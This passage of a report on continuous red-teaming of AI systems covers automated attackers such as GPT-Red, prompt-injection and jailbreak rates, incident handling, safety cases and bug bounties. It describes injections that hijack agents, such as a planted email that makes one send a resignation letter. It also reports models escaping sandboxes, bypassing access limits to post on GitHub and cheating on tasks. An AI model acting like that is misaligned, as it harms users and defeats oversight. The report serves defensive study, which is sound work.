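The largest model tested, Qwen2.5-14B, originally gave harmful answers to 74% of a set of disguised harmful requests. Training on a fixed collection of attacks cut this to about 51%, and self-play cut it to 37%. Both methods also trained the model on ordinary conversations to keep it helpful. Self-play was less effective against X-Teaming, an attack method that plans over several messages. X-Teaming's success rate against the same model fell only from 76% to 66%. The models had practised mainly on single messages, which may explain the difference.

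The experiment also shows why the target needs to keep changing. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed target, 86% of its attacks ended up using a single tactic. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

Later projects vary the design. *MAGIC* (2026), for instance, uses separate models for attacker and defender. Such projects are hard to compare because, as *ACEA* (2026) points out, the field has lacked a common arena in which any attacker can face any defender.

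A round of repair helps some models far more than others. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes a purple-team experiment in which researchers attacked three openly available models, trained them on the results and attacked them again. The attack success rate fell by 17 to 83 percentage points for Qwen, but by no more than 3 points for Llama. The attacker needed two to four times as many queries against the repaired Llama, but an attacker who has time and needs only one working prompt would still gain almost as much as before.

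By December 2025, OpenAI was using such a loop on the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas, a product with real users. The agent can read pages, click and type on a user's behalf, so a successful prompt injection could lead it to send email or move money. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains that the attacker first tries a draft injection in a simulator. The simulator returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, which the attacker uses to revise the draft, often several times. This gives OpenAI's attacker an advantage over outsiders, who can't see the agent's reasoning.

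In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter. OpenAI says the attacker also discovered strategies that had not appeared in its human red-team campaign or in reports from outsiders.

OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on these attacks and released it to all Atlas users. Some attacks revealed weaknesses in the monitoring or in the agent's standing instructions, so OpenAI also strengthened the safeguards around the model. It can also feed new techniques it sees real attackers use into the loop. The company did not publish attack success rates from before and after the update, so the case shows that the loop can lead to repairs in a live product but not how much safer they made it. OpenAI says prompt injection is "unlikely to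 ever be fully 'solved'".

### GPT-Red

In July 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, an automated red-teamer for many kinds of agents. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report in *GPT-Red* that the company started from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained it with about as much computing power as it uses for the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model. They call the training the largest documented safety training run.

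To get enough scenarios, the team converted tasks that OpenAI already used to train its models. The system interrupts an agent that is browsing, coding or reading email and lets GPT-Red edit one thing the agent is about to read. As OpenAI adds tasks to teach its agents new skills, it can convert those too.

GPT-Red has to follow rules meant to match what a real attacker could do. It may change a single tool's output or a few unprotected files, but not the user's instructions to the agent. It usually sees the user's latest message and can test draft attacks on the target a limited number of times. Automated checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, and GPT-Red gets no reward for it.

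In early experiments with only one defender, attackers often settled on a narrow set of strategies, so the team trained GPT-Red against many defenders with different weaknesses to make it probe each one. Attacks from an early version often failed when the team reran them on other models, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to each target. In a separate experiment, defenders trained against a learning attacker improved faster and ended up more robust than those trained against a fixed one.

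OpenAI then used the finished GPT-Red to write attacks for training GPT-5.6. Earlier versions of the attacker had already helped train other models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to Wallace and colleagues, or GPT-5.3 according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026). According to the announcement, GPT-5.6 Sol, the main version of the model, had one-sixth as many failures as the company's best production model from four months earlier on OpenAI's hardest benchmark of direct prompt injection (users overriding the developer's instructions).

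GPT-Red also outperformed people in one comparison, finding a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios from a public competition, while human testers succeeded in 13%. Part of this gap probably comes from the chance to practise on the target. GPT-5.5, without GPT-Red's special training, did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack, and much better when it could test drafts on the target first. Wallace and colleagues caution that the result doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than people in general, because people may think of scenarios or types of attack that it misses.

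GPT-Red's attacks can also work outside a simulation. OpenAI had an AI agent running a vending machine in its office, and gave GPT-Red a description of the system and a simulated copy to practise on. GPT-Red then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and also offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the flaws and says new safeguards are being tested.

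### What a failure rate of 0.05% means

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks. If every attempt had an independent 0.05% chance of success, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9995^1000). About 1,400 attempts would raise that chance to 50%.

Real attempts aren't independent. Failures may cluster in a few scenarios, as they could in Gray Swan's tests. If the model always fails in one scenario in 2,000 and never in the rest, trying 1,000 randomly chosen scenarios once each has about a 39% chance of finding a failure. Attacking a single scenario 1,000 times is no more likely to find one than attacking it once.

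OpenAI's 0.05% success rate is an average over all of GPT-Red's attempts. If those include rough early drafts, its final attacks may succeed more often. Real attackers also improve with practice, though the developer may close their accounts before they do.

The figure also leaves out indirect attacks, in which a third party hides instructions in something an agent reads. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that these succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 3.77% of attempts, about 75 times the direct rate. TechRepublic adds that neither rate is the probability of a breach in real use.

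OpenAI ran the same kinds of tests on GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, by the Chinese business journalist 鲍, gives the results for GPT-6 Sol, which paying ChatGPT users received in October, and GPT-6 Luna, which serves free users. The last column shows how many indirect attempts an attacker would need for an even chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts are independent.

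| Model | Direct attacks that succeed | Indirect attacks that succeed | Indirect attempts for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.05% | 3.77% | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Not reported | 2.94% | 23 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.01% | 0.21% | 330 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.01% | 2.87% | 24 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.21% | 4.20% | 16 |

Astra improved greatly, but the progress did not carry over fully to the cheaper models. GPT-6 Luna's failure rate on indirect prompt injection is higher than GPT-5.6 Luna's and about 20 times Astra's. OpenAI may have changed the tests or strengthened the attacker between the two releases, so the newer Luna is not necessarily weaker. Still, users who hear that GPT-6 resists prompt injection need to know which model the claim refers to.

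An indirect attack can also reach many people at once. If 10,000 agents read a web page with hidden instructions, and the instructions work on 0.21% of them, the attacker hijacks about 21 agents with a single attempt.

### Will the defence hold against a stranger?

A target trained against one attacker may learn to resist that attacker without becoming much harder for others to attack. He and colleagues found evidence of this when they compared two automated red-teamers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on a small model. PISmith succeeded in 69% of its attacks during training and RL-Hammer in 33%, but training the model on PISmith's attacks protected it less against new ones. They trained one copy of the model on each red-teamer's successful attacks, then tested both copies with attacks that neither had seen. The strongest of these succeeded 47.5% of the time against the copy trained on PISmith's attacks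 and 27.5% of the time against the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

He and colleagues blame much of the difference on repetition. An attacker that finds one effective strategy can keep earning rewards by rewording it, and the target then faces thousands of versions of the same attack. Rewarding the attacker for using different words doesn't solve this, because the attacker can change the wording and keep the strategy. Their system, PIPETTE, gives extra reward for successful attacks that don't resemble strategies the attacker has already found. On one standard benchmark, attackers that could adapt to the trained models succeeded in 0% to 10% of cases, depending on the model.

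OpenAI tried to avoid the problem by using many defenders, and it offers several kinds of evidence that the gains carry over. Wallace and colleagues kept GPT-Red's strongest attacks, some complete sets of tasks and all coding agents out of GPT-5.6's training. In tests on these, the model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, well short of its near-perfect scores elsewhere, but the team had deliberately chosen hard cases. GPT-5.6 also resisted every human attack from the 2025 competition, once the team had corrected a grading error, but those attacks were old and were not adapted to the new model.

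OpenAI tested Astra on jailbreaks spread over several messages, using attackers that were "quite different" from those used in training, and Astra did better than earlier models. But OpenAI built these attackers too, so a test by an outside company is more informative.

Gray Swan's tests provide a comparison for prompt injection. GPT-Red's success rate on indirect attacks fell about 18-fold between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, from 3.77% to 0.21%. In Gray Swan's tests, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts in 27.0% of scenarios for Sol and 8.5% for Astra. If the attempts were independent, this would correspond to a fall in the success rate per attempt from about 2.1% to 0.6%, or roughly 3.5-fold.

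Astra did improve against outside attacks, but much less than against OpenAI's own attacker, GPT-Red. Some of the gap may come from differences between the tests. Gray Swan used 1,810 selected attacks from its 2026 competitions, covering different scenarios, and if failures cluster in a few scenarios, the conversion to a single attempt would be unreliable. But a gap like this would also be expected if Astra had partly learned to recognise GPT-Red.

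Two developers could test this more directly by exchanging attackers. Each would train its model against its own attacker, then use both attackers to test the versions from before and after training. If a model improved tenfold against its own developer's attacker and twofold against the other's, most of the gain would be specific to the attacker it had trained with. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red to itself so that malicious users can't get its abilities, so an exchange would need strict security or a trusted third party to run the tests.

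### When refusing looks like safety

Liu and colleagues found that an existing training method called LLM-LAT almost eliminated harmful answers from a Llama model, but reduced the share of harmless requests it answered from 92.4% to 0.4%. LLM-LAT would have looked like the best defence to anyone who checked only the attack success rate. Under self-play, the same Llama model still answered about 95% of harmless requests.

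For agents, the equivalent is abandoning the task. According to He and colleagues, this often happens because the developer gives one score to a whole task. If an agent reads eleven documents and the last contains an attack that works, the low score doesn't show which step went wrong, so the agent may learn to distrust documents in general. PIPETTE instead gives feedback on each small piece of the agent's output, so training can discourage the steps that followed the attacker and reinforce those that served the user.

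OpenAI says it tested GPT-5.6 for this problem and found its ordinary abilities unaffected. The company concludes that the model became better at resisting hostile instructions and did not simply refuse more. GPT-Red's design supports this conclusion, since the defenders earn their reward by finishing the user's task.

An earlier OpenAI experiment suggests that such training can have milder side effects. OpenAI trained GPT-5 Mini to give a developer's instructions priority over a user's when the two conflict. Its scores on science and mathematics questions held steady, and on one test it became much less likely to refuse legitimate requests. But in comparisons of ordinary chat answers, its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%. Users might notice slightly worse chat answers, although OpenAI lists these results under the heading "No capability regressions".

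Newer models may also become too suspicious. 鲍 reports that GPT-6 models sometimes mistook warnings and access limits for prompt injections in OpenAI's tests of whether models respect them. A deployed agent that made this mistake might ignore a genuine warning from its owner's security software.

### What attacker and target may both miss

GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5, and OpenAI trained it against other OpenAI models. If all these models handle a certain language or kind of fraud poorly, GPT-Red may never use it in an attack, and the targets will never be trained to resist it. Nobody has measured how large these shared blind spots are. Starting from the developer's own model is still convenient because, as He and colleagues point out, the developer doesn't need a stronger model from elsewhere.

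The attacker and target also share a grader. In an example from Wallace and colleagues, the target was told never to use emojis or special symbols. The attacker asked it to reply in Chinese, and the automated grader counted the Chinese characters as a violation. The loop rewarded this attack even though it did no harm. The opposite error is more dangerous. If the grader misses a harmful action, the attacker gets no reward for causing it, the target gets no training to avoid it, and the reported failure rate stays low.

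The rules of the loop can exclude whole types of attack. CAISI broke into ChatGPT Agent by combining prompt injection with flaws in the surrounding software. A loop that only lets the attacker edit what the agent reads would probably miss that combination. GPT-Red has also had less training on images, attacks over several messages and jailbreaks. GPT-5.6 was trained on GPT-Red's attacks, but AISI still found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round.

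OpenAI says it will keep using human and outside red teams, several layers of safeguards, and monitoring alongside the loop. People are most useful here for finding attacks that the loop's rules don't yet allow. After a discovery like CAISI's, engineers could build a simulated version of the flawed software, let the attacker use it, and write a grader that recognises a successful break-in. The loop could then search for thousands of variations of the attack.

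## Monitoring deployed models and turning incidents into tests

An automated loop finds only the attacks its rules allow, so some new kinds of attack will first appear against the released product. To catch them, a company needs attack-surface monitoring, which means knowing every point where outsiders can influence its AI system and watching what arrives there. Monitoring makes the system safer only if someone fixes the flaws it reveals and checks that they stay fixed.

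### Knowing what to watch

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, divides testing into eight phases in its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026). They are planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence (keeping a foothold), impact assessment, reporting and remediation. OWASP also stresses reproducible findings. Retesting isn't a separate phase, so a team that follows the list has to include it in remediation.

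Mapping the attack surface produces an inventory. For a company that has built an agent on someone else's model, it might look like this.

| Part of the system | What to record | Changes that should trigger a test |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Exact version of each model and classifier | A new version, further training, a switch to a cheaper model |
| Prompts | The agent's standing instructions and who can edit them | Any edit |
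| Tools | What each tool can do, and whether anyone can undo it | A new tool, or a new function in an old one |
| Data sources | Who can write to each source | A new source, or outsiders gaining the ability to write to an old one |
| Permissions | Files, accounts and money within the agent's reach | Wider access, or the end of a human approval step |

The danger often comes from a combination of a system's parts. Hidden instructions on a web page, for example, can't make an agent leak a file if the agent has no access to files. The company should therefore pair each source that outsiders can write to with each action that could do harm, and list the pairs. Six sources and four actions make 24 pairs. A new tool that can send money adds six more, one for each source, and testers should start with those.

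Some triggers come from outside the company. The model's developer may update it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, or a researcher may publish a new attack that works on an unchanged system. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI itself has to revise a model's safety report after further training or a riskier integration, and to reassess the model every six months.

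A small company can run some of the tests with free software. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026) shows how to try prompt injections on a model with garak, an open-source scanner from NVIDIA. But ready-made attacks won't cover tools the company built itself.

### From an alert to a stored test

Suppose an online shop has an AI agent that reads customers' emails and can pay refunds of up to €50. It normally pays about 40 refunds a day. One Thursday it has paid 70 by noon, and a monitor raises an alert.

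An analyst looks through the refunds and finds that 30 of the emails had the same receipt attached. Hidden text in the receipt tells the agent that a manager has already approved the payment. The shop has lost at most €1,500 and no customer data, so she rates the incident as serious but not critical and assigns it to an engineer.

The engineer sends the receipt to a private copy of the agent 50 times, and the agent pays 31 times. Last week's version never pays. The only difference between the versions is Monday's update, which let the agent read attachments. That update should have triggered a test because it gave outsiders a new way to influence the agent.

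The engineer temporarily routes every email with an attachment to human staff. This stops the losses, but honest customers who attach a receipt now wait a day for their money. For a lasting fix, he changes the refund tool so that it pays only when the shop's records show a returned item. Hidden text may still fool the agent, but the tool will not pay without that record.

The original receipt now fails all 50 times. The red team then writes 40 variations, and two of them work by getting the agent to record a return that never happened. The engineer removes the agent's permission to edit those records, and both variations fail in another 50 runs each. He replays 500 genuine refund requests to make sure honest customers still get their refunds, then lifts the temporary block.

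The receipt and the two successful variations go into the shop's regression suite. Each entry should include the text of the attack, the versions of the model and its instructions, the tools and permissions the agent had, how many times to run the attack, and what counts as a pass. Without these details, a later failure to reproduce the attack might only mean that someone set up the test differently.

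A suite grows quickly. With 1,000 entries run 50 times each, testing every change to the system would take 50,000 runs. The shop could run a small selection after each change and the full suite every week, and retire tests for tools it no longer uses. If it trains a classifier on past attacks, it should keep some variations of those attacks out of the training data. Otherwise a perfect score might only show that the classifier has memorised the examples.

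### Incidents at OpenAI

In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) described teams that monitored its models in use, acted against abuse and passed the lessons to its safety researchers. The company tightened this system in 2026, after models in an internal hacking test escaped their isolated environment in July and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, covers research, use by employees and public release. After release, OpenAI blocks harmful requests as they arrive, and AI agents and human reviewers investigate past use, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). They look for users involved in hacking, biological weapons or attempts to copy the model, and for misbehaviour by the model itself. They can combine evidence from several accounts, which helps detect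 attackers who split their work between accounts to avoid notice. OpenAI monitors its most capable models in most, but not all, internal and external uses, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

An incident can also come to light through an employee, a user's complaint, a regulator or the press. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that staff then rate its severity, contain it, look for the root cause and work on a longer-term solution. They hold a review afterwards "if needed". The framework's section on incidents doesn't mention rerunning the attack after the repair.

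OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes problems with a model built to work alone for long periods, which employees were using before any public release. In one test, the model was told to post its results only on the company's internal chat. It got around the restrictions on outside access and posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other people working on the same public challenge had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

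OpenAI's tests before internal release had missed this kind of behaviour. The company paused access and built new tests from the failures. It also trained the model to remember its instructions during long jobs, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, since each step can look harmless alone. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the rest to be of low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious evasion in the following weeks.

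This retest is only modest evidence. OpenAI gives no figures and notes that a replay doesn't always reproduce the misbehaviour, because the model's behaviour varies and the rebuilt setting is imperfect. The company also rated the severity itself. One missed case was a command that could have stopped every program the model had permission to stop, and it failed only because it timed out.

In a second incident, on 20 September, a research model gained limited internet access during training. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but OpenAI took about another 2.5 hours to stop the job, 日本時事新聞 reports. Almost nine-tenths of the delay came after the review began, so a faster detector would have made little difference. OpenAI's system now pauses the work automatically when a monitor finds that a model has reached the internet. Staff can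 also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the instruction.

OpenAI has also set deadlines for publicly disclosing misbehaviour by its models. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company will disclose straightforward cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, which often involve other organisations, will take longer. OpenAI announced the deadlines in September 2026, when it disclosed six incidents, the oldest from October 2025.

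### Repair from a single example

Retraining a large model can take weeks, so researchers have looked for faster repairs. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well a developer could block a new type of jailbreak after seeing very few examples of it. They gave an AI model one successful attack and had it write many similar ones, which they used in several defences. The best defence was a classifier trained to recognise the attacks.

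After seeing one example of each type of jailbreak, this defence cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold for attacks of the same kind and more than 15-fold for unfamiliar variations. If both had worked 24% of the time, these reductions would leave success rates of 0.1% and 1.6%, so an attacker who changed the method would succeed about 16 times as often as one who didn't. The experiment gave the defender the examples, but in real use someone first has to find them among millions of conversations.

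Anthropic adopted a similar approach in May 2025. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* describes safeguards meant to stop Claude Opus 4 from helping with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The company planned to make jailbreaks harder to develop, detect those that still occurred, and improve its defences in response. For example, it could generate synthetic versions of a discovered jailbreak and train a new classifier on them. The approach has limits, and the encoded jailbreak that government testers found led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards.

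### Deciding when the risk is too high

Even a developer that makes repairs quickly has to decide whether its product is safe enough to keep offering. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to decide. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. In the paper's example, a hypothetical developer argues that its AI assistant doesn't raise the expected harm from a certain kind of large-scale attack above a threshold.

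Experts write a representative set of harmful requests. A red team then tries to get the protected assistant to fulfil them, and the developer records how much time the team spends getting past the safeguards. When an account would have been banned, the developer tells the team but leaves the account open so that the work can continue. It then adds the time that a separate team needed to get a new account to the recorded total.

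Next, the developer works out how many attackers this extra time would discourage. Say an attacker needs answers to *r* requests and makes *Q* a day, which takes *r*/*Q* days without safeguards. If getting past the safeguards takes another *E*(*r*) days, then

*p*_with(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_without(*r*/*Q*),

where *p*(*t*) is the chance of a successful attack after *t* days of work. The attacker ends up with the same chance of success but has to work longer for it.

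Suppose an attacker needs 60 answers and makes two requests a day. Without safeguards, this takes 30 days. If getting past the safeguards adds a day and a half per request, the total rises to 120 days. If 40% of would-be attackers are willing to work for 30 days but only 5% for 120 days, the safeguards stop seven out of eight of those who would otherwise have put in the time. To estimate the yearly risk, the developer combines these chances with the expected number of attempts and the damage from a successful one, then subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant.

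The red team keeps working after release, sometimes for months. It follows social media and buys jailbreaks on black markets, as real attackers might. If someone posts a universal jailbreak that anyone can use, *E*(*r*) falls to nearly zero, and in the example all 40% return. The developer sees the estimated risk rise and has to repair the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access to the assistant before the risk crosses the threshold.

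Clymer and colleagues allow one month for this response, a period they call arbitrary. In their example simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards, but the risk takes three months to cross the threshold because attackers need time to use what they learn, so a one-month response would be fast enough.

The weakest assumption is that the developer will learn about a new jailbreak soon after attackers do. If repairs take a month, the three-month margin leaves two months to notice the problem. A monthly test with a 30% chance of finding a given flaw takes 2.8 months on average to find it, which is too long. If a criminal group keeps its jailbreak private, the red team won't find it posted anywhere, and the developer may mistake the group for ordinary users if its requests look harmless.

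The argument also works only for harm that takes a long time to cause. Clymer and colleagues leave faster threats as an open problem, and by December 2026 hacking had clearly become one. With its safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours to break into AISI's hardest test network. If a jailbreak had the same effect as switching off the safeguards, a developer that took a month to respond could be far too late. Against such threats, a developer has to block the attack as it happens or limit who can use the model's most dangerous abilities.

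Even for slow threats, the result depends on experts' guesses about how many people would attempt an attack and how long they would keep trying. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". It is probably more useful for showing whether risk is rising than exactly how high it is.

### Four numbers to publish

A developer that says it tests continuously should publish figures that let outsiders judge the results. Four measures would cover most of what outsiders need to know.

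| Measure | Definition | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | From the first successful attack or harmful action to the first alert | Leaves out flaws that nobody has found |
| Time to repair | From that alert until the public version passes a retest | Hides a temporary block that ended the danger earlier |
| Share of flaws that return | Repaired flaws that work again within a year, divided by all repaired flaws | Looks low if nobody reruns old attacks |
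| Wrongly refused requests | Share of legitimate requests that the safeguards block or the model refuses | Depends on which legitimate requests the testers choose |

When a monitoring programme improves, its average time to detect flaws may get worse at first. If it finds a flaw that has gone unnoticed for nine months, the average goes up even though users are safer. The developer should therefore also publish the number of flaws found and the slowest cases, along with the median.

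Developers should count a repair as finished only when the public version passes testing. AISI couldn't check the final safeguards on GPT-5.5 because of a configuration problem, so that repair would have counted as unfinished. Developers should report the time to a temporary block separately, because a single "response time" could refer to different stages of the response. In OpenAI's September incident, detection took 15 minutes, stopping the job took a few hours, and training of the most capable models resumed only after 1 October.

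The fourth measure guards against repairs that stop attacks by making the product useless. For example, a service might receive a million requests a day, 1,000 of them attacks. The developer can adopt a strict filter that blocks anything resembling an attack, or spend longer on a targeted repair.

| | Before | Strict filter | Targeted repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed | 100 (10%) | 20 (2%) | 30 (3%) |
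| Legitimate requests refused | 4,995 (0.5%) | 29,970 (3%) | 5,994 (0.6%) |
| Extra refusals per attack prevented | – | 312 | 14 |

The strict filter prevents ten more attacks a day than the targeted repair, but it also turns away about 24,000 more legitimate requests, or 2,400 for each additional attack prevented. If the developer reports only the attack success rate, the strict filter looks better because that rate leaves out the rejected legitimate requests. Rejecting that many may be justified if the attacks could help someone build a biological weapon, but it almost certainly isn't if they produce fake restaurant reviews.

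### Reading users' conversations

The strict filter would also create a privacy problem if reviewers opened every blocked conversation. It would block 980 attacks and 29,970 legitimate requests a day, so about 97% of the conversations they read would come from people who had done nothing wrong. Some of those people would have asked about an illness, a divorce or trouble at work.

Developers can limit the intrusion on users' privacy by having software screen conversations first and showing staff only the most suspicious ones. They can also record who opens each conversation and delete conversations after a fixed period. When engineers turn an incident into a test, they can replace the names and details with invented ones so that the regression suite doesn't permanently store users' private messages.

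Developers can also study patterns without reading individual conversations. In 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a system in which an AI model summarises conversations, leaves out identifying details and groups similar ones together. Staff see only groups above a minimum size. Clio helps them spot a popular jailbreak or a network of accounts doing the same thing, but the minimum size would hide an attack that only one person has tried.

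Under some business contracts, the developer doesn't store the customer's conversations. The developer can still run a classifier as each request arrives, but it can't search past conversations to see whether a newly discovered attack had worked before. It may have to rely on the customer to keep records and report incidents.

Account bans do little good if a banned user can open a new account in a minute, so Clymer and colleagues include identity checks among their example safeguards. But these checks also require honest users to give up their anonymity. A developer could reserve the checks for people who want access to a model's most dangerous abilities.

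### Comparing models in public

Companies' own measures are hard to compare because each company chooses its own tests. In early December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how often AI agents from different companies cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios.

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
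| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences are far too large to dismiss as noise, and two of Google's models score 8.0% and 62.8%. A customer who switches to another model from the same company may therefore get a very different agent, so the inventory has to record exact versions. The tracker measures whether agents break rules on their own, so a low score doesn't show that a model resists jailbreaks or prompt injection.

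An average over 25 scenarios can also hide failures concentrated in a few of them. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others has an average cheating rate of only 4%, but a company whose work resembles that scenario should avoid that model. Customers would need the results for each scenario to spot such a failure.

Even if a model never cheated in the 25 scenarios, it could still cheat in up to about 11% of the situations agents face (at 95% confidence), assuming the scenarios were a random sample of those situations. Real work also involves tools, permissions and company rules that no general test includes.

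Cheating is also hard to detect. AISI counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly forbid. It uses another AI model to search the records for cheating, and because that monitor can miss cases, AISI treats its rates as lower limits. NIST had people confirm each case of successful cheating that its tool found, which removes false alarms but doesn't recover the cases the tool missed.

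A test that stays the same becomes less informative over time. Developers may train their models on similar scenarios, and an agent with internet access may find the answers online, which NIST calls "solution contamination". Gray Swan could counter both problems by keeping some scenarios secret and replacing others regularly. Recent incidents would be a good source of new scenarios, because they show what agents do in situations testers had not thought to set up.

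## Bug bounties, competitions and the reporting of flaws

A company's monitors can catch an attack only after someone has tried it on the product. Outside researchers may find a flaw before a criminal does, if they have a reason to look for it and somewhere to report it. Bug bounties pay people for the flaws they report. Competitions run for a few days or weeks and offer prizes, while partner networks give selected experts occasional work or funding. Some researchers report flaws to a company unprompted.

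The rules vary, but the table shows the usual pattern for jailbreaks and prompt injection. A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract that forbids a tester from revealing the findings.

| Channel | Who may take part | What earns payment | Who checks the finding | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid bounty | Applicants the company accepts, usually under an NDA | A jailbreak that meets the company's standard | The company | The company, and others only if it agrees |
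| Timed competition | Usually anyone who signs up | Successful attacks, speed, or being first | Automated judges, sometimes with human experts for appeals | Sponsors and government institutes, with a small part made public |
| Partner network | People or laboratories the company selects | Commissioned work, or a grant that requires no findings | The company, or the researchers themselves | The company, and the public if the researchers publish |
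| Unsolicited report | Anyone who can find the right address | Usually nothing | The company, if it responds | The company, and sometimes other developers or the public |

### What a bounty pays for

Bounties are well established for ordinary software. In the year to June 2026, Microsoft paid 562 researchers more than $20 million for 2,531 eligible reports, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges*. That is about $8,000 per report. OpenAI has since raised the top reward in its bug bounty to $172,000, including bonuses, for exceptional critical findings, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*.

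Bounties for jailbreaks are smaller and more restricted. One of Anthropic's early programmes offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in a high-risk area such as biological weapons. Participants attacked unreleased safeguards, so the programme was more like a pre-release campaign than continuous testing.

Checking a jailbreak requires judging the model's answer as well as confirming that it gave one. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic checked reports in a private programme. The company graded the answers that participants submitted, told them which ones had passed a set threshold, and let them resubmit each report once. If at least two answers passed, staff retrieved the original conversations and graded them again to make sure the report matched what the model had written.

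Anthropic's security bounty excludes reports too vague for staff to reproduce the problem. This rule is sensible for software, but a genuine jailbreak may not work every time. If a jailbreak works on half of all attempts and the company tries it only once, the company has a 50% chance of rejecting a valid report. Five attempts would give it a 97% chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.5^5).

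### Anthropic's eight levels

In February 2025, Anthropic and the bounty platform HackerOne ran a challenge that let the public attack a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by new classifiers. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes eight levels, each with a question about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that the model was supposed to refuse. Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first participant to pass all eight levels with different jailbreaks and $20,000 to the first to pass them all with one universal jailbreak.

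Over eight days, 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats with the model. Four teams passed every level and shared $55,000. One team used a universal jailbreak, another used a nearly universal one, and two used several separate jailbreaks.

Anthropic's classifiers stopped almost everyone, but the best attackers got past them in little more than a week. The share of failed chats alone would have made the defence look much stronger than it was. Anthropic also learned which ways of disguising requests worked, such as codes and role play, and therefore where its classifiers needed attention.

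### Do 62,000 successes mean 62,000 flaws?

A month later, AISI and other sponsors backed a much larger competition on Gray Swan's Arena platform. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their own rules, such as by showing one patient another patient's medical records. They succeeded more than 62,000 times. The agents ran on 22 models in 44 simulated settings, and every model failed at every kind of task at least once. Instructions hidden in material the agent read worked in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

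Many of the 62,000 successes were variations on the same trick, so the total overstates the number of separate vulnerabilities. The successes average about 64 for each combination of model and setting. The prizes encouraged repetition, because part of the $171,800 rewarded the total number of successes. A participant with one good method could earn more by reusing it than by looking for another. Automated judges made the first decision on each attack, and government experts heard appeals.

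*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks from a single participant worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine of the models. A developer that fixed the weakness they exploited might stop all 63 at once.

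The attacks in this contest had to stay hidden from the user. For example, an attack on an email-sorting agent succeeded only if the agent marked an urgent message as read and then gave its user a summary that didn't reveal this. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action and an AI model graded whether the final reply concealed it. Participants didn't know which company's model they were attacking, so they couldn't use a company's reputation to pick an easy target.

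Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Real attackers would probably have a lower success rate, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action the agent had to take.

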